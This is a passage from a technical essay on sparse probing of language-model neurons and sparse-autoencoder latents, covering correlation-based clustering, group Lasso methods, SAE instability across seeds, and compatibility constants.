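| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
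| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These values imply that neuron 3 is exactly 0.8 times neuron 1 plus 0.6 times neuron 2. Neurons 4 and 5 are close substitutes, and neuron 6 is unrelated to the rest. The label is

y = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.5x₄ + ε

so the active set is neurons 1, 2 and 4. Merging by canonical correlation goes like this:

| Merges | Clusters | Highest canonical correlation between clusters |
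|---|---|---|
| 0 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} | 0.9 |
| 1 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4, 5}, {6} | 0.8 |
| 2 | {1, 3}, {2}, {4, 5}, {6} | 1 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6} | 0 |

The value rises to 1 after the second merge because neurons 1 and 3 together determine neuron 2. It is lowest after the third merge, so the automatic rule keeps three clusters. Any τ below 0.8 gives the same result. But setting τ to 0.85 would stop the merging after one step, leaving neurons 1, 2 and 3 in separate clusters despite their exact dependence. The criterion compares clusters two at a time, so it can miss a dependence among three features if τ is too high.

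Ordinary clustering makes the same three merges, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and then two more at a distance of 1. The largest jump is from 0.2 to 0.7, so the rule stops after two merges and leaves neuron 2 on its own.

With the three clusters from canonical correlation, CRL runs a Lasso on three averages. These are uncorrelated, so an average stays in the probe if its covariance with y is larger than λ/2 in absolute value. The covariances are 0.8 for {1, 2, 3}, 0.475 for {4, 5} and 0 for {6}. At λ = 0.2, CRL therefore selects the first two clusters and drops neuron 6. In a finite sample, neuron 6 would have some covariance with y by chance, but with 1,000 examples and noise of variance 1, it would enter the probe in only about one in 500 datasets.

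CGL finds each cluster's best prediction of y and keeps the cluster if that prediction's standard deviation is above λ√mᵣ/2. The standard deviations for the three clusters are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their thresholds at λ = 0.2 are 0.17, 0.14 and 0.1, so CGL selects the same two clusters.

A plain Lasso at the same λ selects neurons 3 and 4, because using neuron 3 incurs a smaller penalty than using neurons 1 and 2. It finds only one of the three active neurons, while CRL and CGL find all three but also select two inactive ones, neurons 3 and 5. Neither CRL nor CGL can identify which neurons within a cluster are active. In the first cluster, even unlimited data would not make this possible, because several different sets of coefficients make identical predictions.

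### Grouping during or after a first selection

Some methods leave the grouping to the penalty. The elastic net does this loosely, by moving the coefficients of correlated features closer together. Bondell and Reich's OSCAR (2008) can make them exactly equal, with the penalty

λ₁ Σⱼ |βⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ<ₖ max(|βⱼ|, |βₖ|)

which adds, for each pair of features, the larger of their two absolute coefficients. If two identical neurons need a combined weight of 1, the larger coefficient is 1 when one neuron has all the weight and only ½ when they share it. With two neurons correlated at 0.99, of which only one is active, a λ₂ of 0.02 is enough to make the coefficients equal if data are unlimited. The ordered weighted L1 norm (OWL) generalises this. It sorts the coefficients by absolute value and charges a higher rate for the larger ones, and OSCAR is the special case where the rates fall in equal steps.

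With penalties such as the elastic net and OSCAR, a researcher does not have to cluster the features separately. But the groups these penalties produce depend on the labels, so two concepts probed on the same activations can produce different groups. Bühlmann and colleagues also object that the elastic net and OSCAR do not explicitly use the correlations between features, and still have trouble when groups of features are nearly linearly dependent.

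Faletto and Bien combine clusters with repeated fits on random halves of the data. They count how often the Lasso selects at least one member of each cluster, rather than how often it selects each feature, so selections are no longer divided among interchangeable copies. For prediction, they average the members of each important cluster, and one version gives more weight to members that the Lasso selected more often. They contrast this with the protolasso, which keeps only the member of each cluster that correlates best with the label. Keeping one member is fine for prediction, but for identifying neurons it brings back the arbitrary choice that clustering was supposed to avoid.

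Clustering after a first selection step can greatly reduce computing time. *Efficient Clustering of Correlated Variables and Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) describes one such method, the Adaptive Cluster Lasso. It runs a plain Lasso, adds every feature whose correlation with a selected feature exceeds a threshold of at least 0.7, clusters only this reduced set, and then applies CRL or CGL. In simulations with 1,000 features, it took between one and eight seconds, compared with about 2,500 seconds for clustering all the features and then running CGL.

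They also report lower prediction errors in most settings, but these are hard to trust. The errors they give for the older method match those that Bühlmann and colleagues had published, down to the standard deviations, so the two methods probably did not run on the same simulated data. Some of the new method's errors are also well below the noise variance, which is not possible on average for new data.

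The shortcut depends on the first Lasso finding a feature strongly correlated with each active feature. In the six-neuron example, the Lasso finds neurons 3 and 4. A threshold of 0.7 then adds neurons 1 and 5 but misses neuron 2, which is active but has a correlation of only 0.6 with neuron 3. Clustering all the features first would have kept neuron 2. Gauraha and Parui prove that their method finds the right groups, but under conditions that rule out cases like this one.

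### Clustering the neurons of a language model

Most probes predict a yes-or-no label, so the logistic loss replaces the squared error in CRL and CGL. The clustering step stays the same because it does not use the labels. *A Two-Stage Variable Selection Approach for Correlated High Dimensional Predictors* (2021) gives the group Lasso for this case, with the usual penalty on coefficients. Kwémou (2012), in *Non-asymptotic Oracle Inequalities for the Lasso and Group Lasso*, proves bounds on the error of this estimator under a condition on the correlations similar to the one for squared error. Varoquaux and colleagues used a sparse logistic regression for their object-recognition data. According to *Group Lasso for generalized linear models in high dimension* (2013), the method's main drawback is that the groups must be known in advance, and clustering is meant to supply them.

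Switching from squared error to logistic loss changes which correlations matter. Near its solution, logistic regression behaves like a squared-error regression that weights each example by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a "yes". An example with p = 0.5 has about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.99. Two neurons could therefore be near-copies on text as a whole but easy to separate on the borderline examples, or the other way round. The clustering theorems do not account for this weighting.

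The number of feature pairs is a bigger practical obstacle. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feedforward neurons across its 32 layers, which makes about 105 billion pairs. Storing one correlation for each pair would take around 420 gigabytes. A single layer has only 103 million pairs, which is easy to handle. But clustering one layer at a time can't group near-copies from different layers.

Computing the correlations is feasible even at larger scales. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared the 98,304 neurons of one model with those of four others on 100 million tokens. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, did the same for pairs of models with up to about two million neurons, on roughly 10 million tokens. Both studies searched for neurons that recur across models, but the arithmetic is the same within one model.

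The merging is harder, because the usual methods take time proportional to at least the square of the number of features, and canonical correlations take much more computation to update than averages. Hoyos-Idrobo, Varoquaux and colleagues (2016), in *Recursive nearest agglomeration (ReNA)*, describe a method that avoids giant clusters and whose running time grows only linearly with the number of features. They designed it for structured signals such as images. For neurons, a researcher could merge each neuron only with its most correlated partners, though this could miss dependence that doesn't show up in any single pair.

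Shilov and colleagues have grouped neurons at this scale, although by shared influence on predictions. They connected neurons that were repeatedly among the five most influential in their layers on the same prompts, then divided the resulting network into groups at six levels of fineness. Groups from the best single level could account for at least one layer's contribution on 5.7% of new prompts, compared with 10.3% for groups from all six levels together. They also warn that each level assigns a neuron to only one group, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Clustering by correlation at a single τ has both limitations, since it uses one level of fineness and assigns each feature to only one group.

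The strongest practical argument for clustering first is that it needs no labels. A researcher may have only 2,000 labelled examples of deception, but can run the model on as much ordinary text as computing resources allow. The extra text lowers the error margin for canonical correlation from a useless 1.3 towards 0.04, though the real margin will be larger because tokens from the same passage are not independent and activations are far from Gaussian. For ordinary clustering, the extra text helps mainly with rare neurons. A neuron that fires on one token in 100,000 will probably never fire in 2,000 examples, but will fire about 100 times in 10 million tokens. The researcher can also reuse the same clusters for every concept, so the clusters can't be tuned to make any one probe look good.

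But clusters from ordinary text may not fit the labelled data. For example, the "person" and "politician" neurons could end up in different clusters on general text but be nearly identical in the labelled examples. The Lasso would then choose between the two clusters almost as arbitrarily as between two neurons. A researcher can check for this by recomputing the canonical correlations between clusters on the labelled examples and merging clusters that are too strongly correlated, provided the clusters are small compared with the number of examples. The correlations should also be computed from the same kind of activations the probe uses. If the probe uses averages over a passage, the correlations should too, since two neurons that fire on different words of the same sentences are nearly unrelated token by token but strongly correlated once averaged.

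## The case for changing the features before selecting

Clustering is meant to improve how neurons are chosen, but some researchers think neurons are the wrong candidates. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, the early-layer neurons that fired on "social security" also fired on many unrelated phrases. Clustering doesn't help with this, because a cluster has every meaning of every neuron in it.

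The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model that represents concepts as directions in its activation space can fit in many more concepts than it has dimensions, provided the directions are nearly at right angles. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations this way, with 16,384 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. The cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour averaged only about 0.15. But with about 21 directions for every coordinate, very few concepts could have a coordinate to themselves.

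### Clusters that depend on the choice of axes

The residual stream's coordinates are also arbitrary, so clusters of them change when the space rotates. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that any merging threshold below 0.9 puts them in one cluster. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which have variances of 1.9 and 0.1 and a correlation of zero, so they end up in separate clusters. Similarly, rotating the whole stream onto its principal components makes every correlation zero on the text used to compute those components, so clustering by canonical correlation merges nothing at any positive threshold.

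The Lasso also depends on the axes. If y equals x₁, the probe uses one coefficient, but after x₁ and x₂ are rotated by 45 degrees it uses two, each of size 0.71. A dense probe with a squared penalty makes the same predictions either way, because rotation leaves sums of squares unchanged. A cluster of residual-stream coordinates therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of axes. This objection doesn't apply to feedforward neurons, because the nonlinear function is applied to each one separately. The main objection to using them is that they are polysemantic.

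### Latents as candidates

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies different candidates. It takes an activation vector h and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z holds the latents, usually several times as many as h has coordinates, and σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the matching latent determines how much of that direction goes into ĥ, the reconstruction of h. Training makes ‖h − ĥ‖² small while keeping z sparse. The original design penalises the sum of the latents, as the Lasso penalises coefficients. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each token, BatchTopK does the same across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. The average number of non-zero latents per token is called L0.

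Like clustering, training an SAE needs no labels, so a researcher can use the same SAE for every concept. The latents also don't depend on the choice of axes, since rotating the activations and the SAE's matrices together leaves z unchanged.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran sparse probes on latents like this:

1. Run the model on each labelled text and record the residual stream at the last token.
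2. Pass that vector through the SAE's encoder to get the latents.
3. Rank the latents by the difference between their average values in the two classes, and keep the top k (usually 16 or 128).
4. Fit a logistic regression with an absolute-value penalty on those k latents, choosing the strength of the penalty on validation data.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used the same recipe with 1,024 latents. They point out that latents have different scales, so in the third step one with large values can outrank another that separates the classes better. They add that Kantamneni and colleagues got better results from a normalised ranking when k was below 32. That range matters to someone who wants to name the features behind a concept, so standardising the latents first seems sensible.

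### Latents against raw activations

Kantamneni and colleagues tested these probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets, including news headlines, spam, grammaticality and logical entailment, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. They compared the probes with logistic regression and four other methods on raw activations. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them, and compared the test results.

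With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly. SAE probes gave no average improvement when examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test text differed systematically from the training text.

Another group's earlier study had favoured SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why. Their SAE probes beat the raw-activation methods on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. Taking each latent's highest value over all tokens increased this to 19.6%, but it also gave the SAE probes information from the whole text, which the last-token baselines didn't have. Adding a raw-activation probe that learns how to weight the tokens to the baselines reduced the share to 8.7%.

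Newer SAEs have not clearly changed this. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a design that beat the available alternatives on the probing tasks in SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. On the artificial activations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench*, logistic regression reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. That comparison puts the SAEs at some disadvantage, since the regression was trained on labels and each latent was used as a classifier without label training.

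None of these experiments compares a few latents with a few neurons. The raw-activation probes use every coordinate, so they show that latents lose some information, but not that selecting neurons would work better. Kantamneni and colleagues do cite one direct comparison, in which Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) found latents worse than neurons at separating different kinds of geographic fact.

The better argument for latents is that they make the probe easier to interpret. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a sycophancy probe trained on latents was less accurate than one trained on the residual stream, but nearly all its weight was on a handful of latents. The residual-stream probe had thousands of small weights and no outliers, as we would expect if the relevant direction is not aligned with any axis.

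Kantamneni and colleagues give an example from CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A single latent, which seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, reached an AUC of 0.76, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels were mislabelled. A vote by three large language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels. On those examples, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression on raw activations. A feature learned without labels seems less likely to reproduce their mistakes. But logistic regression could also be used to find mislabelled sentences, so the SAE was not essential for finding the problem.

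As with neurons, though, good probing accuracy is weak evidence that the latents are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder frozen at random values, or with the decoder kept close to them. These SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%.

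In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they varied the amount of training data. Single-latent probing accuracy was about the same with 5 million tokens as with 500 million, but only 2% of the latents from the 5-million-token run closely matched a latent from the 500-million-token run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A researcher could therefore get equally accurate probes from two SAEs but identify mostly different latents.

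### How correlation gets into the latents

Changing the features still leaves a Lasso problem. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that once an SAE's directions are fixed, finding the ideal latents for a token is itself a Lasso problem, with the token's activation vector as the labels and the directions as the features. The SAE's encoder approximates the solution in a single step. The ambiguity that clustering was meant to deal with can therefore arise inside the SAE, before anyone fits a probe.

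Correlation between concepts causes trouble when L0 is too low. Suppose concept A is present in 40% of inputs overall but in 70% of the inputs that contain concept B, and that each adds one unit of its own direction, at right angles to the other. The SAE adds a constant vector to every reconstruction, so let this supply 0.4 units of A's direction. Now take an input with B where the limit on active latents leaves no room for A's own latent. The expected squared error along A's direction is

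0.7 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.30

If B's latent also contains 0.3 units of A's direction, the error falls to

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Training therefore favours a latent for B that mixes in some of A. If A were less common when B is present, the best amount of A to mix in would be negative.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2026) demonstrated this with five artificial concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. One concept was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. When they lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct directions, the latents for the other four concepts each picked up a positive component of the first, or a negative component if they made the correlation negative.

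In a larger version with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, they compared a trained SAE with one they built from the correct directions, both at an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88, so choosing by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct SAE. They also prove that when an SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the correct directions are not even a local minimum of the error. Too high an L0 also mixes concepts, but in their experiment it left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 affected all of them.

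Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, sparse probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. A single latent selected by a probe on one of these low-L0 SAEs may mix the concept with whatever tends to occur alongside it.

Larger artificial datasets provide weaker evidence. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the strength of random correlations among their 16,384 concepts while holding L0 at 25. Explained variance rose for most SAEs and F1 fell slightly, which fits the mixing account, but the effect was small. They suggest that overlap between directions and the hierarchy among concepts obscured it.

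The correlations in that experiment were also weak, so it provides little evidence about near-copies. The method for generating the correlations scales them all down when any concept shares too much of its variation with the others, which keeps the typical correlation between two concepts' underlying tendencies to fire below about 0.1.

 

Chaudhry and colleagues studied similarity between the directions themselves rather than between the times at which concepts appear. They gave 1,024 artificial directions a shared component and varied its size. With no shared component, every type of SAE worked reasonably well. When the shared component raised the typical cosine similarity to about 0.9, more than 95% of the latents in TopK SAEs were dead, meaning they never fired. An SAE trained with an adaptive elastic net, which reduces the absolute-value penalty on latents that are already active, did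 better.

| Activations | L0, roughly | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, similarity 0.9 | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

On the real models, the elastic net kept more latents alive but reconstructed the activations less well. None of these SAEs used the extra training terms that normally revive dead latents, so TopK would probably have fewer dead latents in ordinary use. The Llama TopK SAE contained at least one pair of latents with a cosine similarity of 1.000. The two latents in such a pair are interchangeable for reconstruction, much like two identical neurons in a Lasso.

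### Latents that change with the random seed

If several sets of latents reconstruct the activations about equally well, chance should affect which set an SAE learns. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting values. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of any latent there.

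About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. The stable share collapsed in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, although automatic descriptions of those latents could still score well. Reproducibility therefore provides information about latents that a plausible description may not.

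The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44%, and automatic descriptions of them mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents from the reconstruction, taking four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

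The unstable latents occupied a similar region across SAEs, even though the individual latents did not recur. Their directions had an effective rank of about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents. The leading directions from one SAE's unstable latents also explained the unstable latents of other SAEs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on another.

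A small artificial model suggests how this could happen. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 directions at random in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane, then formed each input by summing eight of the 100. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because any direction in a plane is a combination of two others and many sets of latents can cover the same plane. This resembles the neuron that was a scaled sum of two others, except that the dependence is among directions instead of activations.

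Gerasimov and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism that may not explain every unstable latent. The overlap between SAEs across the full subspace is weaker evidence than it seems, since a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length. The agreement among the leading directions is better evidence, though some of it may reflect the directions in which GPT-2's activations vary most.

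The share of unstable latents depends heavily on the type of SAE. At an L0 of about 60, it was 9.8% for TopK, 3.4% for JumpReLU and 0.3% for the original absolute-value penalty, though the last explained less of the variance. Raising the L0 of a TopK SAE from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%. *Sparse but Wrong* advises a higher L0 for most public SAEs to stop them mixing concepts, so following that advice may make more latents unstable.

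Latents that are stable across seeds can still be wrong. When L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct directions whatever the starting point, so every seed could produce the same blend of two correlated concepts. Retraining with different seeds detects arbitrary choices but not a bias that all the runs share.

### Which latents belong in a group

These results give some support to selecting groups of latents. If a probe selects an unstable latent, its name means little outside that one SAE, but the subspace around it may recur in others. Grouping adds much less for a stable latent. However, the recurring subspace in GPT-2 is far too broad to be useful, since it includes about 1,600 latents and more than half of the dimensions. Nobody has yet shown that it divides into small, reproducible pieces like the plane in the artificial model.

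Clustering by correlation may also fail to find such pieces. Latents in the same plane respond to roughly the same two numbers, but the step that sets most latents to zero can make them fire on different inputs, so their activations can be almost uncorrelated. Comparing directions pair by pair can fail too, because two directions in a plane may be at right angles. Canonical correlation between groups of directions would detect the plane, but it equals 1 for any two groups whose numbers of independent directions add up to more than the dimension of the space. Because there are so many more latents than dimensions, the merging could easily end in one giant cluster.

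Feature splitting raises a different problem, because a concept that has one latent in a small SAE often has several more specific ones in a larger SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after they translated the text into French. The latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. If another latent covers the French phrase, the two will almost never fire together. In a dataset where each fires on a quarter of the examples, their correlation is −0.33, and in ordinary text, where both are rare, it is close to zero.

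If the labelled examples include both languages, a Lasso can select both latents without clustering, as with the neurons for different sports. If the examples are only in English, the French latent doesn't improve the fit, so the Lasso leaves it out and the probe fails on French text. Grouping the two latents would fix this, and their average would detect the phrase well in either language. But the researcher would have to group them by their directions or meanings, because correlation doesn't indicate that they belong together.

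General and specific concepts are hard to group for a similar reason. Suppose "dog" applies to 10% of inputs and "golden retriever" to 1%, all of which are also "dog" inputs. The correlation between them is only 0.30, well below the usual merging thresholds, even though one implies the other. An SAE can also use one fewer active latent on golden retriever inputs by adding the "dog" direction to the "golden retriever" latent and leaving the "dog" latent inactive. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it lowers the correlation to about −0.03. A probe for dogs then needs both latents, but clustering by correlation would put them in separate clusters.

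## Whether grouping makes the answer identifiable

Clustering neurons or latents helps only if the clusters are easier to distinguish using the labelled data than the individual features are. Statisticians measure how distinguishable they are with the compatibility constant, which is near zero when different sparse probes give almost the same predictions. There is one version for single features and another for clusters, so we can check how much grouping helps.

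### The constant for single features

Let S be the active set, with s features, and let u be a change in the coefficients. Write u_S for the part of u on active features and u_N for the part on inactive ones. van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009), in *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso*, define the constant as

φ² = min over u of s · (1/n)‖Xu‖² / ‖u_S‖₁², subject to ‖u_N‖₁ ≤ L‖u_S‖₁

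The ratio compares the size of the change in the predictions to the size of the change in the active coefficients. The constraint restricts u to a cone. Without it, φ² would usually be zero when there are more features than examples, because some changes in the coefficients would leave every prediction the same.

The cone is harmless because the Lasso's own error lies inside it. Let u = β̂ − β, and let λ₀ be at least (2/n)|εᵀXⱼ| for every feature j. The inequality that gave the earlier prediction bound then becomes

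(1/n)‖Xu‖² + (λ − λ₀)‖u_N‖₁ ≤ (λ + λ₀)‖u_S‖₁

With λ = 2λ₀, this implies ‖u_N‖₁ ≤ 3‖u_S‖₁, so L = 3. A stronger penalty narrows the cone towards L = 1. Using φ² to replace ‖u_S‖₁ with the change in predictions, and rearranging, gives

(1/n)‖Xu‖² + λ‖u‖₁ ≤ 4λ²s/φ²

Statisticians call this an oracle inequality because, apart from φ² and a logarithm, it matches the error we would get if an oracle told us the active set. The second term on the left limits the total error in the coefficients to 4λs/φ². If every active coefficient is larger than that in absolute value, the Lasso can't set any of them to zero, so screening succeeds. This requirement on the coefficients is the beta-min condition with the constant written out.

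Now suppose one neuron is active among ten, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The combination of the other nine that best imitates the active neuron gives each a weight of 0.9/8.2, or about 0.11. These weights add up to 0.99, which is inside the cone. The combination explains 9(0.81)/8.2, or 89%, of the active neuron's variance, so

φ² = 1 − 9(0.81)/8.2 ≈ 0.11

With uncorrelated neurons, φ² would be 1. The correlation therefore makes the bound on the coefficients nine times as high, and since λ shrinks like 1/√n, offsetting this takes 81 times as many examples. That is an overestimate, because an ordinary regression on the ten neurons would need only nine times as many examples to estimate the active coefficient equally well. *The Lasso, correlated design, and improved oracle inequalities* (van de Geer and Lederer, 2011) reduces some of this overestimate by showing that strongly correlated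 features allow a smaller λ. In the most favourable cases, its bound on the coefficients grows almost like 1/φ instead of 1/φ².

Geometrically, φ/√s is the shortest distance between two sets: the combinations of active features whose absolute weights add up to 1, and the combinations of inactive features whose absolute weights add up to at most L. When L = 1, the quantity 1 − φ²/2 behaves like a canonical correlation between the active and inactive features, but with a limit on the sum of absolute weights instead of the sum of squares. For the ten neurons, this quantity is 0.944, and the ordinary canonical correlation between the active neuron and the other nine is 0.943. This makes canonical correlation a natural criterion for clustering.

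The value of 0.11 assumes that the correlations are known exactly. Van de Geer and Bühlmann show that φ in a sample can fall below its true value by at most (L + 1)√(ds), where d is the largest error in any estimated correlation. For Gaussian features and one active neuron among 14,336, their bounds guarantee a positive φ in the sample, with 95% probability, from about 26,000 examples if the neurons are uncorrelated. If the active neuron has nine partners at a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee requires about two million examples. These are worst-case figures, but they show that little can be proved about a plain sparse probe with 2,000 labels.

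### Exact selection needs a stronger condition

Regressing any inactive neuron on the active one gives a coefficient of 0.9, which is below the limit of 1, so the ten neurons meet the irrepresentable condition. Van de Geer and Bühlmann note that features with equal positive correlations always meet it. This condition allows the Lasso to select exactly the right neuron, given enough data. But the margin for noise is only 0.1, so λ has to be about 4.4 times λ₀ to exclude the other nine, and a larger λ makes the active neuron harder to detect.

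They also prove that a slightly strengthened irrepresentable condition implies compatibility, and show by example that the converse is false. A small version has four uncorrelated active neurons, each with a coefficient of 1, and a fifth, inactive neuron whose correlation with each of them is 0.4. Here φ² is 0.36, well above zero. But regressing the fifth neuron on the other four gives coefficients that add up to 1.6, which violates the irrepresentable condition. With unlimited data and λ = 0.2, the Lasso gives the active neurons coefficients of 0.83 and the fifth neuron 0.17. Screening succeeds, but exact selection is impossible, because the Lasso selects the fifth neuron at every λ where it selects anything.

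*Constraints and Conditions* (2016) describes compatibility as the weakest standard condition for estimating coefficients accurately and for having squared prediction error shrink roughly like 1/n, instead of 1/√n, with sample size n.

The Lasso can't predict at the fast rate without compatibility, so the condition is more than a convenience for proofs. Bellec (2018) shows this in *The noise barrier and the large signal bias of the Lasso* for any features, any active set and any positive λ. *Some exercises with the Lasso and its compatibility constant* (2017) had already shown that the standard bounds are tight up to constants in some cases, and *On tight bounds for the Lasso* (2018) gives exact expressions for the Lasso's error when there is no noise.

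Bellec's constant, however, divides by ‖u_S‖₁ − ‖u_N‖₁, so a change that moves weight from active to inactive features lowers it less than it lowers the usual constant. Bellec's constant is 1 for the ten neurons, so their correlation need not harm prediction. For the example with a fifth neuron, its square is 0.8, and the Lasso's squared error without noise is 25% higher than it would be if all five neurons were uncorrelated. A small value of the usual φ² therefore indicates problems with coefficients and selection more than with prediction.

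### The constant for clusters

The cluster group Lasso (CGL) has a constant of its own. For g active clusters, with all clusters the same size, it is

φ_G² = min over u of g‖Xu‖² / (Σ_A‖Xᵣuᵣ‖)², subject to Σ_N‖Xᵣuᵣ‖ ≤ 3 Σ_A‖Xᵣuᵣ‖

where Σ_A adds up the active clusters and Σ_N the inactive ones. Bühlmann and colleagues left the 3 out of the formula in their 2012 preprint, although the next sentence refers to it. The journal version of 2013 includes it.

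This constant measures changes in each cluster's contribution to the prediction, Xᵣuᵣ, rather than in the individual coefficients. Moving weight between near-copies inside a cluster barely changes that contribution, so it adds little error. If the ten neurons form one cluster and are uncorrelated with all other neurons, φ_G² is 1. If each neuron is its own cluster, the formula reduces to the one for single features and gives 0.11. Grouping raises the constant ninefold in this case because it no longer matters which of the ten neurons is active.

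Real clusters are rarely uncorrelated. Theorem 4.1 of Bühlmann and colleagues gives a lower bound on φ_G² that depends on three quantities:

- ρ is the highest canonical correlation between an active cluster and an inactive one.
- ρ_A is the highest canonical correlation between two active clusters.
- Λ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the active clusters' joint correlation matrix, after rescaling each cluster so that its members are uncorrelated. It is 1 if the active clusters are uncorrelated with one another, and 0 if they are linearly dependent.

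For clusters of equal size, the theorem requires ρ_A < 1/g and 3gρ < Λ². It then guarantees that

φ_G² ≥ Λ²(1 − 3gρ/Λ²)²

The factor Λ² covers overlap among the active clusters and is at least 1 − gρ_A. The term 3gρ covers overlap with inactive clusters. The 3 comes from the cone, where the inactive contributions total at most three times the active ones. Each inactive contribution can overlap with an active one by at most ρ. The g appears because the constant compares a sum over active clusters with a sum of squares.

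With one active cluster, Λ² is 1 and the bound is (1 − 3r)², where r is the canonical correlation between clusters. The bound is 0.49 at r = 0.1 and reaches zero at r = 1/3. With five active clusters and the same r between every pair, it reaches zero near r = 0.05.

Unequal cluster sizes change the requirement because the theorem multiplies each canonical correlation by m̄/√(mᵣmₗ), where m̄ is the average cluster size and mᵣ and mₗ are the sizes of the two clusters. If only one cluster is active, its canonical correlation with each inactive cluster must be below ⅓√(inactive size / active size). For example, an active cluster of 30 neurons among unclustered single neurons would need a canonical correlation below 0.06 with each of them.

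These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If only one inactive cluster overlaps with the active one, the true constant is 1 − r². At r = 1/3 the true constant is 0.89, while the theorem's bound is already zero. At r = 0.9 the true constant is still 0.19. The bound is much tighter when a thousand inactive clusters each have a correlation of 0.1 with the active one and are otherwise unrelated. Averaging them cancels most of what is specific to each and leaves the part they share with the active cluster, which lowers the true constant to 0.50, compared with the theorem's 0.49. The theorem's bound depends only on the worst pair of clusters, so it must also hold in this case.

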